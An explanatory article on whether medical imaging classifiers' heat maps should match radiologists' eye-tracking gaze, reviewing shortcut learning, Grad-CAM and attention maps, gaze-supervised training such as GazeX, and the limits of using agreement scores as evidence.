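# Should medical imaging AI look where clinicians look, and how can a match be checked?

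## What eye tracking records and what a model's heat map records

A medical image classifier is a model that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for each of several findings, such as pneumonia, fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from many thousands of past images, each labeled with a diagnosis. The label usually doesn't say where in the image the disease appears, so training reinforces any pattern in the image that predicts the diagnosis.

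Researchers can draw a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced a model's score. They can also use an eye tracker to draw a heat map of where a radiologist looked on the same image. Researchers disagree about how closely the two maps should match. Some train models to match expert gaze, some use the match only to check a finished model, and others doubt that it shows much about how a model reaches its output. Most of the evidence on all sides comes from chest X-rays.

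### The worry about shortcuts

The debate stems from a worry that models learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes one in a dataset of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model that could tell the two hospitals apart could therefore guess the label well without using any information from the lungs.

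The AUC (area under the curve), the usual score for a classifier, is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sorting the images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815 at the third site, in Indiana. A good part of the 0.931 evidently came from recognising the hospital.

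That last figure is rough because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. With a rate of 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on the hospitals it had trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

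Another network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from the two main sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the team divided NIH images into 49 cells, an average of about 36 cells per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

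The problem persisted in later datasets. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained chest X-ray models on PadChest, a Spanish collection, and then covered parts of the images. For all five findings they tested, models trained on whole images did better with the lungs blacked out than with only the lungs visible. Some signs, such as an enlarged heart, lie outside the lung outline, but that hardly explains why a model trained and tested with the rectangle around the lungs covered still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia.

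A radiologist who saw a heat map that peaked on a metal token would know at once that something was wrong. Cases like this account for much of the appeal of comparing models with clinicians.

### From eye movements to a gaze map

*When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* (Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) traces eye tracking in radiology to 1978, when Kundel and Nodine recorded doctors examining chest X-rays. The eye pauses on one spot of an image to take in detail, then jumps to another. The pauses are called fixations, the jumps are called saccades, and the sequence of both is the scan path. Dwell time is the total time the eye spends within a region.

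*REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard public example, a dataset built at the University of Utah. It holds 3,032 recordings of five radiologists reading 2,616 chest X-rays. The radiologists viewed each X-ray on a 27-inch screen and dictated a report, much as they would at work, and they could zoom, pan and change the contrast. A camera below the screen recorded the position of one eye 1,000 times a second, from the moment the X-ray appeared. Before each session, and every 25 cases in the main phase, the radiologist looked at 13 targets so that the system could match pupil positions to points on the screen. The average error after calibration was 0.44 degrees of visual angle.

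The tracker records a long list of positions, and software has to find the fixations in it, so a fixation is already partly an interpretation. In REFLACX, the software identified saccades by their speed (the threshold was 35 degrees a second), size and acceleration, set blinks aside, and treated the steady stretches in between as fixations. Equipment also varies between laboratories. *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists screen-mounted trackers, glasses and webcams, and reports wide variation in precision and data loss between studies.

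To turn fixations into a gaze map, one places a Gaussian (a round spot, brightest in the middle and fading outwards) on each fixation, scales it by how long the fixation lasted, and adds up the spots. In symbols, the value of the map at a pixel p is

G(p) = Σᵢ dᵢ · exp( −|p − fᵢ|² / 2σ² )

where fᵢ is the position of the i-th fixation, dᵢ its duration and σ the width of the spot. A pause of 600 milliseconds counts three times as much as one of 200. REFLACX sets σ to one degree of visual angle, partly to allow for error in the measurement. At the distance the radiologists sat from the screen, one degree is about 1.2 centimetres. If the X-ray fills the height of the screen, that comes to roughly 8 pixels once software has shrunk the image to 224 pixels a side, a common input size for classifiers.

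Summing fixations into a map discards their order. A radiologist who went straight to a shadow and one who found it after a long search can produce the same map. Some newer work keeps the order. In *Seeing through experts' eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) on both the order and the location of radiologists' fixations.

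A gaze map also covers the whole reading, so it mixes all the findings together. The dictation in REFLACX can be used to separate them, because the radiologists tended to look at an abnormality shortly before naming it. The share of fixations inside the relevant area peaked about 2.5 seconds before the mention. A follow-up paper, *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, uses this timing to divide each recording into one map per finding.

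### Gaze is not annotation

An expert annotation is a box or outline that a clinician draws around a finding after deciding what is there. Eye tracking records where the clinician looks before and during that decision, including places they check and find normal.

REFLACX allows a direct comparison between where radiologists looked and where they marked abnormalities, because the same radiologists drew ellipses around the abnormalities after they finished dictating. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues measured the correlation between each gaze map and the ellipses on the same image, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. The average over 96 X-rays was 0.380. When they replaced each gaze map with the average gaze over all the X-rays, fitted to the position of the patient's chest, the correlation was still 0.326. So the gaze on a particular X-ray gives some information about where the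 abnormality is, but most of the correlation can be obtained from where radiologists generally look on any chest X-ray. These figures come from one dataset of one kind of image and may not apply to mammograms or brain scans.

Annotations have their own uncertainty. The overlap between two of them is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal boxes that overlap by half score 0.33, because the shared area is half a box and the total area is one and a half boxes. When all five REFLACX radiologists read the same 50 X-rays, the average IoU between two readers who had both marked a finding was 0.75 for an enlarged heart, but 0.37 for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) and 0.27 for abnormalities of the lung's lining. A model cannot be expected to match an expert's outline more closely than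 experts match each other. IoU also needs regions with edges, and a gaze map has none until someone picks a cut-off, which is one reason to use scores designed for gaze.

Gaze data and boxes or outlines are easy to confuse, and researchers often do so. Much of the work on "human alignment" in medical imaging uses boxes or outlines, but its results are then cited in arguments for gaze. The REFLACX paper motivates the collection of gaze partly with an earlier study by Li and colleagues, in which boxes on 880 chest X-rays improved a model's accuracy. That result is a fair reason to look for a cheaper source of location data, but it isn't evidence that gaze would bring the same gain. Lee and colleagues noticed one practical difference in their own model, which tended to mark a wider area than the annotators had because the gaze maps it was trained on are broader than a tight box.

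### Computing a heat map from a model

A saliency map is any heat map computed from a model and meant to show which pixels influenced the model's output. There are several ways to produce one, and they measure different things.

The simplest kind of heat map uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for a finding would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced these maps, which need only a single backward pass through the network. They show detail down to the pixel but are poor at separating one class from another. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) observed in *Grad-CAM* that gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph look nearly identical. The gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change in brightness, not the effect of removing the lesion.

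Grad-CAM was their remedy, and it remains the usual choice in medical imaging. It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last such layer and works in two steps. It first gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the score over all the cells of the map:

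αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for the finding, Aₖ is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of cells. It then adds the feature maps together according to those weights and sets every negative result to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

Suppose Grad-CAM combines two feature maps with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 and appears bright in the heat map. A cell with values 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues chose to drop negative values so that the heat map would show only evidence for the class. A radiologist's gaze is not filtered this way. If a radiologist inspects a clear lung base to rule out fluid, that area is bright in the gaze map, but Grad-CAM for "fluid" would leave it dark even if it had lowered the model's score for fluid.

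The grid is coarse. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, halves the width of its grid five times, from 224 to 7. The last layer therefore has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the input. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), a study of children's chest X-rays, follows the common practice of stretching this grid over the full image by interpolation. The resulting map looks smooth but is computed from only 49 numbers. If the X-ray spans 35 centimetres of the patient, one cell is 5 centimetres wide, while a lung nodule is by definition no more than 3. *CLARiTy* (2025), a paper on locating disease in chest X-rays, describes Grad-CAM maps as often large and regular in shape, and small nodules as a persistent difficulty. The spots in a gaze map are much finer than these cells, so some mismatch between the two maps is unavoidable.

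Many newer models are transformers, which have no filters of this kind. A transformer divides the image into a grid of square patches, say 14 by 14, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates every token with information from the others, in proportions called attention weights, which add up to one. An extra token, the classification token, collects the information used to produce the model's answer. The quickest way to make an attention map is to take the last layer's weights from the classification token to the patches and arrange them in a grid.

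By the last layer, however, each patch's token contains information from many other patches. Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), is meant to trace the weights back to the input. It averages each layer's table of weights with an identity matrix, which represents the part of every token that skips the attention step, and multiplies the resulting tables together from the first layer to the last. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that neither the raw weights nor the rollout is specific to a diagnosis. If a model scores an X-ray for both pneumonia and an enlarged heart, each method gives a single map for both.

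Researchers also apply Grad-CAM to transformers, where the name covers a family of methods. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, audited 175 papers that did this. The "feature maps" can come from at least six places in each layer, each with a different meaning, and most of the papers did not fully explain their method. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with a version of rollout that uses gradients, on images of blood cells and breast ultrasound. Grad-CAM gave compact maps and rollout gave more scattered ones. Gaze agreement, the closeness of a model's map to a gaze map of the same image, can therefore change when the researcher switches methods, even if the model stays the same.

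Occlusion is an intervention test: it changes part of the image and checks whether the model's output changes, without looking inside the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the output at each position. Where the probability of the right answer dropped, the covered part had mattered. The method is slow because each position needs a fresh run of the model. A 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image takes 625 runs, while Grad-CAM needs one forward run and part of a backward one. But occlusion can reveal things that looking inside the network would miss. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, of a car, the strongest feature in the top layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the output depended most on the wheel.

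### Plausible maps and faithful maps

The car example shows why a heat map should be judged in two ways. A map is plausible if it highlights what an expert would expect, and faithful if it highlights what the model's output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, emphasized this distinction for models that process language. They treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and that claim can be false even if the map looks sensible. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

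Poolpol and colleagues describe both ways faithfulness and plausibility can diverge in medical images. A map may highlight a lesion even though changing the lesion barely changes the prediction. Or a map may be accurate but look wrong to a clinician, because the model does rely on something irrelevant. In the pneumonia example, a map that highlighted the metal token would be faithful but implausible, and far more useful to the hospital than a reassuring map that highlighted the lungs.

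Gaze agreement measures plausibility. The gaze map comes from a person who had no contact with the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that no score of this type can show how a model works, because it relies on knowledge that is independent of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and would exclude all human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because people who could already tell what the model was doing would not need the map. They also doubt that any map is perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, which requires tests on the model itself. Without such tests, a poor match with a radiologist's gaze has at least two explanations: the model may depend on the wrong part of the image, or the map may misrepresent what the model uses.

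## The case for training models to look where experts look

Some researchers train a model so that its heat map matches radiologists' gaze, rather than checking for a match only after the model is finished. In this approach, called gaze supervision, the model is trained both to get the diagnosis right and to agree with recorded expert gaze. The main results come from chest X-rays, apart from one early project on knees.

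### What gaze is supposed to add

A label such as "pneumonia" records a diagnosis but not how the radiologist read the image to reach it. Richard White, a consultant radiologist who worked on a gaze project in Wales, argues in Cardiff University's *Knowing where to look* (2025) that computers already recognise a lung nodule well from its shape and texture. He points out that radiologists also learn where to look, including areas they should review on every image. Lee and colleagues describe one such routine, known as ABCDEF, for airways, breathing, circulation, diaphragm, external and foreign material. In the lungs, the radiologist checks the upper, middle and lower zones in turn and looks for faint white lines, because missing lines can mean that air has leaked around the lung. A model that skips the lower lungs can miss early fluid there, and training on labels alone does not specifically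 teach it to check them.

Boxes and outlines would also supply locations, but a radiologist has to stop and draw them. In *Follow My Eye*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) timed gaze recording against box drawing on knee X-rays. Recording gaze took between 31% and 60% less time, and the saving was largest for the worst knees, which often needed several boxes. The saving could be larger in a hospital, since radiologists read the images anyway.

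Recording gaze takes little effort per image once an eye tracker is installed, but few desks have one. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, attribute the small size of gaze datasets to the need for special hardware and for radiologists in the same place. They asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to use a cursor to trace what they were looking at while they reasoned aloud. This produced 103,592 readings of 50,312 chest X-rays, more than 30 times as many readings as in REFLACX. But a cursor trace is deliberate, which makes it closer to an expert annotation than to gaze, and half the readings took more than 5.3 minutes.

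Supporters also expect gaze to steer models away from shortcuts. When a training set is small, many patterns fit the labels about equally well, and ordinary training does not favor the lesion over the metal token in the corner. Radiologists do not look long at the token, so a penalty for departing from their gaze raises the training loss of a model that relies on it. In *ItpCtrl-AI*, Pham, Brecheisen and colleagues give the example of a model that may treat the diaphragm as an indirect sign of an enlarged heart, because only the final label constrains what it uses.

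This argument applies only to shortcuts in places where radiologists rarely look. In the NIH images, clues to which hospital an image came from were spread over most of the picture, and many of them must therefore have been over the lungs. A model could satisfy the gaze objective and still identify the hospital from those clues.

Training models to look where experts look could also help the clinicians who use them. Lee and colleagues' vision-language model, GazeX, returns a sequence of regions and links each reported finding to a region. A radiologist could follow the sequence, notice that it skipped the left lung base, and look there. Lee and colleagues propose using GazeX for a second look when the radiologist is still unsure after a first reading, and do not want it to write final reports alone.

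### Gaze as input, target or output

The most direct way to use gaze is to feed it into the model with the image. *FixationFormer* (Beckmann and Risse, 2026) turns each fixation into a token that encodes its position, duration and start time, which preserves the order of the fixations. The image tokens draw information from the gaze tokens through attention. On a set of about 1,000 chest X-rays showing heart failure, pneumonia or neither, the better of its two versions was 84.1% accurate. GazeGNN, an earlier gaze model, had a published accuracy of 83.2% but reached only 71.0% when Beckmann and Risse retrained it under their own protocol. This 12-point drop for the same design is a reason to be cautious when comparing published scores in this field.

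Sharma and colleagues similarly gave their cursor traces to vision-language models as a hint, without retraining the models. With the hint, the models identified findings they had missed and reported fewer false ones.

A model that takes gaze as input needs a radiologist to look at the image first, so it cannot sort images before anyone has read them. The gaze may also reveal the radiologist's opinion. If a long pause usually means the radiologist has found something, the model can learn to rely on the pause instead of the image, and some of its accuracy then comes from the radiologist's judgment.

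A model trained to match gaze needs eye-tracking data only during training, and afterwards it works from the image alone. For each training image, the software computes the model's internal map, compares it with the gaze map, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Wang and colleagues did this with class activation maps, a simpler relative of Grad-CAM. Their network scores each diagnosis by averaging that diagnosis's map over all the cells, so any change to the map also changes how the network arrives at the score.

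A model can also learn to predict where a radiologist would probably look, and output this alongside its diagnosis or report. If a separate branch of the network predicts the gaze, the prediction need not affect the diagnosis.

### A loss with a gaze term

Training adjusts a model to reduce a single number, the loss, which is high when the model does badly. Gaze supervision adds a term to it:

L = L_cls + λ · L_gaze

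Here L_cls is the classification error and L_gaze is the mismatch between the model's map and the gaze map. The weight λ determines how much diagnostic error can be traded for a better match. Gaze has no influence when λ is zero, while a very high λ would train the model to copy the gaze map even if that made its diagnoses much worse.

Riju, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *Eyes on the Image*, set λ to 0.3 and built the gaze term from four parts. If A is the model's map and G the gaze map, both 224 pixels a side, then

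L_gaze = w · [ ‖A − G‖² + KL(G′ ‖ A′) + (1 − ρ(A, G)) + |c(A) − c(G)| / 317 ]

The squared error, ‖A − G‖², penalises differences in brightness pixel by pixel, so it penalises even a map with exactly the right shape if the map sits a few pixels too far to the left.

The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the two maps after each is rescaled to add up to one, written G′ and A′. It mainly penalises places where the radiologist spent time but the model's map is nearly empty. A region with 40% of the radiologist's viewing time but only 10% of the model's map adds 0.4 × ln 4, or about 0.55. A region with 10% of the viewing time and 40% of the model's map would add no penalty itself, but it would leave less of the model's map for other regions.

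The correlation term, 1 − ρ, penalises a wrong pattern of bright and dark areas. It doesn't depend on overall brightness or contrast, so a faint map with the right pattern gets a low penalty.

The last part of the loss is the distance between the two maps' centres of mass, c(A) and c(G), divided by the image's diagonal of about 317 pixels. A distance of 32 pixels gives a value of 0.1. This would be a poor measure by itself. If a radiologist looked at both lung bases, the centre of mass would lie between them, near the spine, and a map with a single bright spot there would get a perfect score. The other parts of the loss would penalise that spot.

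The factor w gives more weight to better recordings. It is a quality score multiplied by the square root of the number of fixations, so a recording with 100 fixations counts twice as much as one with 25 and the same quality score. The full loss also has two contrastive terms, with weights of 0.1 and 0.15, which train the model to give similar internal representations to matching items, such as an X-ray and its report.

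The results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Riju and colleagues trained on 1,984 chest X-rays and tested on 400. Without gaze data, the AUC was 0.822 and the F1 score (which balances missed findings against false alarms, from 0 to 1) was 0.597. Adding the gaze loss raised the AUC to 0.823 and left the F1 score unchanged. Training with the fixation sequences but without the gaze loss gave better results, with an AUC of 0.834 and an F1 score of 0.622.

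The headline figures, 0.849 and 0.631, came after the team moved 493 validation images into the training set, which made it a quarter larger. No model without gaze was trained on the same extra images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of gaze from the effect of more data. Adding the gaze loss also barely changed the map, whose average correlation with the radiologists' gaze rose only from 0.229 to 0.237.

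The design may explain why the diagnosis did not change. A small decoder produces the map from the network's combined features. The classifier uses the same features but not the map, so the decoder can learn to imitate gaze without changing the diagnosis.

### From knee X-rays to large pretrained models

Wang and colleagues had more success three years earlier with a simpler loss, a squared error with a learned factor that can reduce the weight given to noisy gaze. They trained networks to grade knee arthritis from 0 (normal) to 4. Two radiologists supplied gaze for 100 training images, and the test set had 1,000 images, of which 38.5% were normal. With 200 training images, gaze raised the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, from 44.7% to 49.9%. With 1,000 training images, it raised the accuracy of the larger ResNet-50 from 61.6% to 64.9%. The gap between training and validation accuracy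 also narrowed, which suggests that the network was memorising less.

Gaze did about as well as boxes in these experiments, but more gaze data did not reliably help. When the team doubled the number of gaze maps to 200, the ResNet-50 with 1,000 training images fell back to 61.7%, almost exactly its score without gaze. Differences of a few points are evidently sensitive to training details. The gaze data also needed cleaning. Software that removed the stretches in which the eye seemed to be searching raised the average IoU between the gaze regions and hand-drawn boxes from 0.32 to 0.40.

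The Cardiff team collected more than 100,000 eye movements from 13 radiologists viewing fewer than 200 chest X-rays. The team used them to train CXRSalNet, a model that predicts which areas of an X-ray radiologists will look at. Radiologists differ in how they search, so having several readers per image should even out individual habits. The diagnostic gain was small. Combining CXRSalNet with other AI systems improved diagnostic performance by up to 1.5%, according to Cardiff University.

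Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like Radiologists*, used gaze at a much earlier stage. Their model, CoGaze, requires gaze data only during pretraining, a general round of learning on images and reports before any particular task. Of the 240,422 chest X-rays in the pretraining set, only 1,711 (0.71%) have gaze data. For those, the model calculates how closely each sentence of the radiologist's dictation matches each patch of the image. Training then pushes these matches towards where the radiologist was looking during that sentence. The gaze map is a soft target that fades with distance from each fixation.

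The paper's summary reports that CoGaze gained 23.2 points in AUC when classifying images without task-specific training. That figure comes from a tuberculosis dataset, where CoGaze scored 0.947 and the next best model scored 0.715. The gain reflects the whole model, which differs from the other models in several ways besides its use of gaze.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the gaze term alone by having the model write reports and scoring the findings in them. Adding the gaze term to the basic training raised the F1 score from 0.507 to 0.522. Taking the patient's history and the reason for the scan away from the full model lowered its F1 score by 0.026, so that information helped somewhat more than gaze.

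How the training used gaze mattered about as much as whether it used gaze. The full model scored 0.525 with the soft target but 0.509 when a hard-edged mask replaced it. The amount of gaze data also mattered. With gaze for only 18 images, the full model scored 0.489, which is lower than the basic training scored with none, and with 182 images it scored 0.507. Liu and colleagues stress how little gaze their method needs. The 1,711 cases they used are few compared with 240,422, but they are a large part of the expert gaze now publicly available for chest X-rays.

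### GazeX

GazeX, published in July 2026, has 2 billion parameters and builds on Qwen2-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model. Lee and colleagues trained it on 2,442 of the REFLACX recordings and kept 590 for testing. They split the data by recording, and some X-rays had recordings from several radiologists, so a few test images may have appeared in training with another reader's gaze.

*GazeSearch* (2025) describes the mismatch between fixations and reported findings as a general weakness of radiology gaze data. To address it, Lee and colleagues took the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned each abnormality in the dictation. Looks at the relevant area peak at about the start of that window, so this method leaves out many earlier ones, which may include those from when the radiologist first noticed the abnormality. Using the same recordings, Pham and colleagues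 kept every fixation on a region from the start of the reading until the end of the last sentence about it. This preserves the first glance but also includes many looks that had nothing to do with the finding.

Software then groups the selected fixations into clusters and gives each cluster a centre and a box. The clusters become the frames of a short "attention video" laid over the X-ray. A finding with three clusters gets three frames, in the order the radiologist looked at them, and a fourth that shows all three clusters.

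GazeX learns from this material through three training modules:

- Fine-grained visual perception gives the model a written finding and has it predict the matching clusters, with their centres and boxes.
- Gaze trajectory mimicking pairs the videos with text, so that the model learns to connect a path of looking with the description of one finding, or a whole reading with the full report.
- Sequential dependency awareness shuffles the frames of a video and has the model restore their order.

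To measure gaze agreement, Lee and colleagues gave the model the radiologists' findings for the test recordings and compared the cluster centres it generated with the real ones. The correlation was 0.629 for horizontal position and 0.626 for vertical. Qwen2-VL, the baseline, reached 0.437 and 0.370.

The baseline was also trained on boxes made from radiologists' gaze, so the gap shows what GazeX's extra training adds to plain gaze boxes. It is little evidence of whether training with gaze works better than training without it. The written findings also help both models, since a reader can tell roughly where to look from a phrase like "left basilar opacity". But GazeX did about as well when it had to write its own findings, with agreement of 0.622 and 0.651 on a related measure, the intraclass correlation.

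A further comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they do not overlap. GazeX averaged 0.872 against individual radiologists, while pairs of radiologists averaged above 0.90. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the team reduced noise by drawing the maps as smooth spots from the cluster centres and boxes, and such spots overlap easily. The score of a map of average gaze would be a better baseline than zero, because radiologists spend most of their time on the middle of any chest X-ray. For single findings, GazeX's similarity to the combined map of all five radiologists was lower, at 0.80 for a widened central chest and 0.79 for fluid in the lungs.

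GazeX missed 27% of the findings that a majority of the radiologists had reported, while the radiologists missed 20% on average. GazeX's rate is about a third higher, though Lee and colleagues call the two comparable. However, the test favours the radiologists, because each radiologist's own reports helped determine the majority.

The ablations, in which the team removed parts of the training, are the best evidence that the method contributes something. Removing any module made the findings less accurate, and accuracy fell most without trajectory mimicking or sequential dependency awareness. This suggests that the order of fixations carries useful information, which an ordinary gaze map discards. It is less clear that the gaze has to come from experts, because the modules also give the model extra practice in connecting text with places in the image. Only a control with scrambled or non-expert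 gaze could separate the effect of that practice from the effect of expert gaze. Separate controlled tests would be needed to show whether this kind of training makes a model more robust at a new hospital or fairer between groups of patients.

GazeX learned from recordings of five radiologists reading frontal X-rays under controlled conditions. In ordinary work, radiologists also compare an image with earlier ones and turn to a side view when the frontal view is unclear, but GazeX could not learn this from the recordings because they include neither. Lee and colleagues have not yet run a prospective reader study, so there is no evidence on whether GazeX makes radiologists faster or helps them miss fewer findings.

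### Predicted gaze and the model's findings

All the agreement figures for GazeX are for locations that it generates as output. The model produces a finding and a place where a radiologist would look for it, and both can be right even if the finding did not depend on that place. For example, fluid around the lung usually collects at the lung base. A model that has learned this can point to the lung base whenever it reports fluid, even if another part of the image led to the report. Only an intervention test on the lung base would show that the finding depended on it. This matters for the promise of an audit because a clinician who checks the displayed sequence may be checking something that played no part in the diagnosis.

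Pham and colleagues found signs of such a split in an earlier model, which predicts gaze and diagnosis through two branches that share the same features. Its predicted gaze overlapped with the radiologists' gaze at an IoU of 0.56, while its Grad-CAM maps reached only 0.25 and lay mostly on irrelevant areas. This gap is what one would expect if the model had learned to predict gaze but was diagnosing partly from something else, though Grad-CAM is too imprecise to prove it.

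Their own model, ItpCtrl-AI, makes the diagnosis depend on the predicted gaze by design. It first predicts where a radiologist would look when examining, say, the left lung. It then blacks out every pixel where the predicted gaze falls below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, dims the others in proportion, and passes only the result to the classifier. On the team's gaze dataset, this gave an AUC of 0.768, compared with 0.745 for the earlier model, which saw the whole image, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy. However, information from the blacked-out areas could still reach the classifier through the shape of the mask, because the network computes the mask from the whole X-ray.

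## The case for using the match only as a check, and the case against relying on it

Some researchers would measure how closely a model's heat map matches where clinicians look, but not use the result in training. They reason that a heat map can reveal a shortcut only if the model hasn't been trained to make the map look right. Other researchers reject the match as a standard because a model may detect real signs of disease that people don't see, and because a heat map can't justify a decision about one patient. The main studies behind both positions use boxes, outlines or ordinary photographs instead of recorded gaze, so their findings apply to gaze only by analogy.

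### Why a trained-for score is weaker evidence

Suppose a hospital tests a chest X-ray model trained only on diagnoses, and finds that its Grad-CAM maps mostly fall on the regions radiologists marked. The training didn't reward well-placed maps, so the match is some evidence that the model uses those regions. If the training did reward them, it may have moved the maps without much changing what the model bases its diagnoses on.

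As a hypothetical example, suppose that 80% of sound models and 20% of models that depend on a shortcut get a high score when nobody trains for it. A hospital that gives a model a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to 80% after seeing a high score. If training for the score means that 95% of sound models and 80% of shortcut models get a high score, the hospital should raise its estimate to only 54%.

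Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, link the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In their experiments, a network had to identify a piece of clothing in artificial images with photographic backgrounds. They added shortcuts to the images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image, each of which tended to appear with one kind of clothing. At test time they broke this association, so a network that relied on the shortcut lost accuracy.

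Two of the training methods acted on the heat map, one by penalising importance outside the object and the other by matching the map to the object's outline. On average, these methods raised the share of the map's weight on the object by up to 14 percentage points, but they raised accuracy on images without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Another method used the same outlines to mask each object's surroundings, and trained the network on the masked images as well as the originals. It raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. The accuracy figures are biased upward because the team chose the strength of each method by its score on the same test.

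When the corner square matched the clothing 95% of the time, a combination of methods made the network rely less on the square and moved its maps onto the object. But the maps became worse at identifying the pixels that changed the output. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the training had changed the map more than it had changed the model. They also note that an ordinary network's map could be highly faithful because it highlighted the square. A person checking that map would have found the shortcut.

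On chest X-rays, too, the maps can change greatly with little change in diagnostic performance. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained four networks on X-rays with radiologists' boxes for 14 abnormalities, and penalised Grad-CAM importance outside the boxes. In a convolutional network, the share of importance inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625, while the F1 score went from 0.690 to 0.692. In three transformers, the share rose six- to elevenfold, and the F1 scores changed by +0.037, −0.014 and +0.016. Most of the change in the maps came with the weakest penalty, a tenth of the full one, which already raised the convolutional network's share to 0.553.

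The networks may have found equally good evidence inside the boxes, or they may have kept using much the same evidence as before while producing better-looking maps. Faruqui and Dubey accept that their scores do not show which happened, partly because they used Grad-CAM both to train the maps and to grade them. Grading with a different kind of map would give a more independent check. In the clothing experiments, the improvement carried over well to closely related gradient maps but only weakly to occlusion maps.

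### Averaging agreement over many decisions

One well-placed heat map could be luck, or the one example a developer chose to show. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, propose averaging the agreement over a whole test set and reporting it beside accuracy:

EA = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ

Here N is the number of images and Aᵢ is the agreement on image i. They compute Aᵢ both as the IoU between the region a person considers important and the brightest part of the map, and as the pointing game score, which is 1 if the map's highest point lies inside the person's region and 0 otherwise. A model that uses only part of the region gets a lower IoU but can still score 1 in the pointing game. However, one stray pixel can change the pointing game score.

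An experiment tested this on handwritten digits with a coloured square in the corner. One network was trained on images in which the colour indicated the digit, and another on images with random colours. Both were over 98% accurate on test images where the colour indicated the digit. But the highest point of the map fell on the digit in only 4.8% of images for the first network, compared with 69.9% for the second. When the test colours were random, the first network's accuracy dropped to 46.1%. The agreement score revealed the problem using only the outline of the digit, so nobody had to guess that colour was the shortcut.

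A test on photographs of faces was closer to real use. Bang and colleagues trained a network to detect smiles on data in which black-haired people mostly smiled and blond people mostly did not. Although its map never peaked on the mouth, the network was 93.6% accurate on test images with a similar bias, slightly better than a network trained on balanced data (91.8%).

However, the balanced network's map peaked on the mouth in only 26.3% of images, so the score has no obvious pass mark. When the team trained three more networks on balanced data, all were 92% or 93% accurate, but their maps peaked on the mouth in 84%, 0.2% and 39% of images. The network with 0.2% mostly used the nose, so it would have looked almost as bad as the network that had learned hair colour if judged by the mouth alone. A radiologist's gaze could mislead in the same way if a disease shows in two places and the radiologist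 needs only one of them.

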